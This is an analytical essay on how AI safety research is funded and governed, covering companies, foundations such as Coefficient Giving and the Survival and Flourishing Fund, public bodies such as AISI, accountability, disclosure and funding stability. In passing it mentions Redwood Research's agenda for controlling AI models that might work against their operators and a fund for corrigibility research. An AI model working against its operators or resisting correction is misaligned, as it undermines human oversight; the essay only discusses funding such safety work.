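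Developers underfund safety by design, but it may not be underfunded overall. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees. Whether that is enough depends on how likely the approach is to succeed, which experts dispute.

Companies and universities have published few papers on how AI affects its users, and developers have an obvious reason not to publish bad news about their products. The evidence that this research is neglected is fairly good, but grants alone would not fix the problem. A foundation could pay ten teams to study whether chatbots encourage dependence, and all ten might still lack access to the user conversations they needed.

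The critics and the largest funders disagree most about how much priority to give discrimination. Silva regards the harm that AI does to black people as catastrophic in itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias. Counting papers cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how likely the future harms are and how to weigh them against present ones. Philanthropic funders are not all on one side. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation helped to fund a study in which Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk for what companies neglect.

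Good proposals that nobody funded would be direct evidence of a shortage, but funders seldom publish enough to identify them. For example, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The fund may have turned away some excellent research for lack of money, or most of the applications may have been weak.

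Public funders also have blind spots. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) argues that the US Defense Department's grants for basic research enlist academics in a military agenda. It also cites evidence that the department changed research on language when it moved from patient funding to rewarding scores on standard tests. The European Union promotes trustworthy AI, but fewer than a third of its AI research calls over two decades mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics, according to an analysis cited in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). The paper criticises philanthropy on similar grounds, finding that major programmes for AI in poorer countries do not require independent evaluation of the finished systems.

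### Would a public fund choose differently?

Defenders of private funding can point out that some safety research has to happen inside a developer. Only a developer's staff can try a new training method on its most capable model before release, so it makes sense for companies to focus on human feedback and testing while others do work that needs less access. OpenAI accepted part of this division of labour when it joined The Alignment Project, arguing that outside teams can pursue ideas that may not fit one organisation's plans.

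Foundations also have a record of backing topics early. Coefficient was funding technical safety research by 2015, eight years before Britain set up the taskforce that became AISI. It gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021, and by 2023 Redwood had set out a research agenda for controlling models that might be working against their operators. Neither companies nor governments were doing much about control when Coefficient funded Redwood. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, and the only paper they knew of that used the term in this sense came from Redwood's researchers. The American government's AI Forge programme now lists control among its topics.

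The Alignment Project comes closest to testing what a public fund would choose. Its 60 projects draw on mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The economists are studying "memory design", which uses the fact that an AI system, unlike a person, can forget on command. The nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. Delaney and colleagues would probably have classified LawZero's project as safety by design, a category with only two of the 80 company papers.

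The institute picked those examples to illustrate the fund's range, so they may be more unusual than the rest. It has published the full list of awards, and someone could sort all 60 into Delaney and colleagues' categories for a proper comparison. Even then, any difference would be hard to attribute to public money, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several foundations helped pay for the same projects.

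A public fund would also rely on many of the same people. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, advises both The Alignment Project and the middle-powers call. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, later AISI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote a paper proposing that AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. The field is so small that a government would struggle to assemble an expert panel with no ties to developers or their funders.

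The fund's instructions would probably matter more than who sat on the panel. If a government asked these experts for the most promising alignment research, they might choose much of what foundations already support. If it asked them to fund only work that developers had no commercial reason to do, as CEPI's rules require for vaccines, the same people would have to turn down some of their favourite projects and look harder at topics like multi-agent safety and verification.

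## Who answers for private funders' decisions?

Private funders of AI safety research answer mainly to their own boards, donors and shareholders. Anyone else can complain about a grant but can't overturn it. Governments answer to voters, but only their own, and a serious AI accident could harm people in countries that had no say in the research.

### Who can change a decision?

Accountability here means a duty to disclose a decision and explain it to someone who can change it. A foundation that publishes every grant with a careful explanation is transparent, but it isn't accountable to its readers if they can do nothing about a bad grant. A foundation also isn't accountable to a trustee who could cancel a grant but never hears about it.

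At a frontier developer, the chief executive and the board set the safety budget. Shareholders may be able to replace the board, but most bought their shares to make money, so they are unlikely to replace it for spending too little on research that helps the company's rivals. A regulator can require particular tests without having any say over the rest of the budget.

A foundation's trustees usually choose their own successors. A living donor can stop giving, so the donor is the person grantmakers most need to convince. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue a charity for misusing its money, but not for picking a lawful project that others consider a poor choice.

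A national institute answers to a minister, who answers to a legislature and eventually to voters. This chain is long, and few people will ever base their vote on AISI's grants. It also excludes people in other countries. If AISI misses a fault in an American model, people in Kenya who use the model cannot vote out the British minister.

| Whose decision | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
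|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Chief executive and board; shareholders indirectly | Published research, but no total budget |
| Foundation | Trustees and main donors | Grants it chooses to announce; tax filings later |
| National institute | Ministers and legislators; one country's voters indirectly | Budgets, audits, answers to legislators |
| International fund | Contributors, under rules they agree on | Whatever those rules require |

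An international fund can answer to several countries, as CEPI does through the board members its contributors elect. Under this arrangement, countries that pay nothing have no vote. A fund could give every country a vote, but the governments paying for it might then contribute less because the others could outvote them.

Public money doesn't guarantee openness. Parliament exempted ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, from the Freedom of Information Act so that it could move quickly. AISI has never published how much most of The Alignment Project's backers gave.

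### The democratic objection to large gifts

The Stanford political theorist Rob Reich set out a well-known case against large foundations in *Just Giving* (2018). Unlike a company or a politician, a foundation has no customers or voters to lose when it makes bad decisions, so it can carry on with a failing programme for as long as its money lasts. Reich sees a foundation's giving as an exercise of power that a democracy should examine, however generous the donor is.

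John D. Rockefeller faced the same objection when he asked Congress to charter his foundation in the early 1910s. To win support, his advisers offered to cap its size, limit its lifespan and let senior public officials veto new trustees. Congress still didn't pass the bill. New York State granted a charter in 1913 without any of these limits.

Reich also objects to the tax treatment of gifts. If a donor deducts a $100 million gift at a rate of 35%, the donor's tax bill falls by $35 million. The government has to raise that money elsewhere or spend less, so other taxpayers in effect pay for about a third of the gift but have no say in where it goes.

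Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, raises an objection that would remain even without the tax break. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that philanthropy can damage equality between citizens even when the gifts do good. Donors gain power over matters that people should decide together, and they may treat recipients as unable to judge what is good for them. On this view, a foundation that picks excellent AI safety projects may still have too much control over how a society protects itself. Her argument supports gifts that leave decisions to others, such as unrestricted grants.

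A funder that pays for most of a small field affects which tests regulators will have available in five years, which is a reason to give the public a say in its decisions. The case is weaker for small donors, since it seems odd to demand a vote on their useful spending when rich people can buy yachts without asking anybody. A government can't always make up for a foundation's choices by funding what it left out, because both need the same few researchers.

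### Long experiments and unpopular causes

Reich would keep foundations, and his defence of them starts from the same lack of accountability. Companies need returns fairly soon and politicians need results before the next election, but a foundation can try something that may take 20 years and will probably fail. If the experiment works, a government can adopt it with voters' consent, and if it fails, the public has lost relatively little.

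Some AI safety funding fits this description well. Coefficient Giving backed Redwood Research's early work when hardly anyone else would have, and a US government programme now funds research on control, the field Redwood helped start. The public funding matters to Reich's argument because it gives elected governments a chance to judge the experiment.

The defence weakens as the foundation grows. An experiment is small compared with the public system that might adopt it, but AI safety has no large public system. Coefficient expects to commit more this year than all the easily identified government programmes combined, so its choices are more like setting the field's budget than running an experiment.

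Coefficient Giving also no longer cites patience as its main reason for acting alone. It now has a team that plans for the possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a huge scale, will arrive within a few years. Its argument for moving quickly may be right, but a funder who expects the decisive events that soon cannot also rely on governments having 20 years to study the results. Coefficient also has teams that hedge across longer timelines, and Reich's defence suits their work better.

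Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has a different defence. He told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, those with a strong ethical case but neither the support of most voters nor paying customers. He said this is partly why Coefficient funds so much global health work, which mostly helps people who can't vote in the donor's country. The same argument applies to farm animal welfare.

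Berger's point fits AI safety as a whole less well. Voters don't want AI systems to cause disasters, and governments in several countries have set up institutes without a taxpayer revolt. The point works better for particular lines of research, such as mathematical theory about systems that don't exist yet, which few voters would ask for. Saunders-Hastings could reply that donors most need to persuade people, instead of going around them, when a cause lacks majority support. Berger might answer that a donor can do both, and that waiting for a majority would have left the field with no early research.

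### The Gates Foundation and the WHO

A private funder can gain influence over a public body without gaining a vote, as the Gates Foundation has at the World Health Organization. Member states govern the WHO. Since 2017 the foundation has had "official relations" with it, a status that lets the foundation attend and speak at meetings but not vote. In 2022–23 the foundation gave about $830 million and was the WHO's third-largest contributor, after the United States and Germany.

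The Gates Foundation's influence at the WHO comes from the way the WHO raises money. Members' compulsory dues cover less than a fifth of the budget. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, and contributors usually specify what the money is for. Much of the foundation's money for the WHO has gone to eradicating polio.

Suppose the members vote to spend $100 million each on polio and diabetes, and a donor offers $80 million for polio only. If dues bring in $100 million, the members can use $20 million to complete the polio budget and give the other $80 million to diabetes, which is close to what they voted for. If dues bring in only $20 million, diabetes gets at most $20 million and polio gets at least four times as much as diabetes, even though the donor overrode no vote and funded something the members wanted.

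The donor's influence therefore depends on how much unrestricted money the organisation has. In 2022, WHO members agreed to raise their dues in steps until these cover half of the core budget, which would give members back some control. But in January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave, and in May the members approved a 2026–27 budget of $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. If the Gates Foundation gave the same $830 million again, its share would rise to about 20% because a government had left.

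The foundation didn't force governments into this position. They could have paid higher dues years ago, and they also want to eradicate polio. But nobody elected the people who decide how much of the WHO's money should go to polio, and a health minister who wanted to spend it differently would have to persuade them or find the money elsewhere.

An international AI safety fund could easily end up in the same position. If governments put in $30 million with no conditions and a foundation added $200 million for interpretability alone, most of the money would go to interpretability however the governing board voted. The board could limit this by accepting large gifts only into the general budget, though some donors would then give less or nothing.

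### What funders disclosed in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation's openness varies a lot between its programmes. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation's first AI resilience grants were "to be shared publicly soon". The Foundation had published no list by 1 November, and the ten latest items on its news page a few days later didn't include one. Yet in *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced all 163 American nonprofits chosen to share $50 million for community projects. The Foundation may be withholding some resilience grants because they are unsigned, or because they involve biological or cyber defences that it would be unwise to describe, but these reasons are unlikely to cover every grant.

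The Foundation's larger promise is even harder to check because it has no deadline. Euronews (2025) reported that the Foundation had committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience without saying how quickly it would spend the money. Zaremba's essay repeats the figure and says only that the money will come "in the years ahead". If the Foundation spent $1 billion every year, as it planned to in its first, $25 billion would take 25 years.

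Tax filings show what American charities spend, but only after a long delay. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the Foundation had given about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 of its holdings. That ratio makes the Foundation look less generous than it was, because it took its present form only in October 2025 and couldn't quickly turn its shares into cash. If its next accounts take as long to come out, outsiders may have to wait until December 2027 for a full record of its 2026 grants.

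Coefficient announces more of its AI safety grants, but its public database gives a badly wrong idea of where its money went this year. Manifund found that the database was missing three large grants: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to about $240 million, as much as all 75 of the 2026 grants listed under Coefficient's main AI fund. Coefficient has announced all three, so it isn't hiding them, and the database may be months behind.

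The Survival and Flourishing Fund had a more public failure. Evaluators recommend grants to its donors, and Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the process. In 2026 SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that early messages to evaluators wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, when it could only advise. Chief executive Ethan Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake. According to Manifund, he also said that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had declined to handle some grants the evaluators had recommended.

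The panel raises an accountability problem. SFC invited organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, so some applicants may have had their proposals judged by competitors for the same money. Five of the nine organisations have not agreed to be named, and SFC doesn't show applicants any organisation's opinion. Anonymity may well make the advice franker, especially in a field where advisers could later need an applicant's help, but it also prevents applicants from pointing out an adviser's conflict of interest.

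*SFF is very suboptimal*, a wider critique by one of the 2026 evaluators, describes the process as slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators. But it rates the decisions as "moderately good", probably achieving more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. This is one evaluator's guess, and outsiders don't have the records needed to check it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund looks like the least accountable of the three partly because it has published the most about its own mistakes, so this evidence doesn't show that it is. A funder that made all its decisions in private would have no published mistakes to explain. The fund also names most of its evaluators. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* identifies nine of that year's twelve.

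### Twelve days or seven months

A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient reported both facts itself and presents them as improvements. The approval rule describes a typical grant, so more than two people may have approved the $160 million for Resolution.

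CEPI's largest investments need the consent of its contributors' council as well as its board. The Alignment Project took almost seven months to award much smaller grants.

The extra review is worthwhile if it saves more than the delay loses. Suppose a funder has ten proposals for $10 million each, and one is worthless. A six-month review would find it and save $10 million, but it would also delay the other nine, worth $90 million. If a year's delay reduces a project's value by 20%, six months reduces it by about 10%, or $9 million across the nine, so the review saves about $1 million overall. If powerful AI is close and a year's delay reduces a project's value by 40%, the six-month delay loses about $18 million, which is more than the review saves.

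These numbers are invented, and they leave out any harm a bad grant does beyond wasting money. A project could publish a method that helps attackers, or hire ten scarce researchers away from more useful work. If the bad grant in the example would also have done $10 million of damage, the review would save $20 million and be worth having even at the higher cost of delay. A funder could reasonably decide most grants quickly and keep slower review for the few that could do serious harm.

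Explaining a decision afterwards takes much less time than reviewing it beforehand. Coefficient could approve a grant in 12 days, publish the amount and its reasons within a month, and ask an outsider to review a sample of its past grants each year. None of this would delay a project. It wouldn't make Coefficient fully accountable, because the outsider couldn't reverse anything, but the donors and the board could act on what they learned, including before the next payment on a multi-year grant. Coefficient describes the $10 million for Tsimerman as an *initial* grant, which suggests that it may decide later whether to pay more.

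The most serious practical objection is that write-ups take staff time, which Coefficient says already limits how much good it can do. Time spent writing up an old grant can't go to a new one. That might be a fair excuse for a $20,000 grant, but a few days of writing would be very little work relative to $70 million.

### How long the money lasts

Private funding can disappear quickly. The FTX Future Fund, which counted AI safety among its main causes, had committed about $160 million in grants by September 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders supplied the money, went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its promises. Some organisations lost money they had planned to spend, and the bankruptcy estate later looked into recovering payments others had received.

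Other private funding has declined more gradually. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, distributed $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund. It closed in August 2026, partly because of institutional friction over some kinds of grant. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this money had arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

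A private funder can also withdraw support from an individual. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth because its donors objected to his public statements. The fund announced the decision and gave its reason, which many funders would not do. A private donor is entitled to do this. An American government agency that did the same would risk a free speech lawsuit, and a judge could order it to reconsider.

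OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of a company changing its mind. OpenAI promised the team computing power for four years and disbanded it after ten months. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI moved the work to other teams, so its total spending on safety research may not have fallen, but nobody outside the company could check that or hold it to the promise.

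Governments also change their funding plans. AISI's budget was due to fall by 9% before inflation in 2026/27 and then stay flat, but a Treasury top-up has since more than made up for the cut. Public funding looks better in this episode than private funding does in the Superalignment one, because the government had published the planned budget. Anyone could see the cut coming and argue against it, and another part of government could change it. It is not known whether any such argument influenced the Treasury.

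Public money may also arrive late. AIP's *The Week of March 16, 2026* (2026) reported that the White House budget office had been slow to release the year's money to the National Institutes of Health, America's main funder of medical research. Such delays can leave a laboratory unable to pay its staff even though Congress has approved the funding.

Multi-year promises help only if they are specific. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over "three to seven years", according to Manifund. That could mean anything from about €7 million to almost €17 million a year, and a group deciding whether to hire permanent staff would want to know the yearly amount. British plans for AISI give a figure for each year, but a new government could revise them. A signed grant agreement, by contrast, binds a foundation for as long as it has the money to pay.

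Researchers would probably be safest with several funders whose money comes from different places and runs out at different times. Funders can also limit the damage when they leave. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it set aside about $2.8 million, mostly for people who had already applied, and about $0.9 million to start a successor. The FTX Future Fund's grantees, by contrast, had almost no warning.
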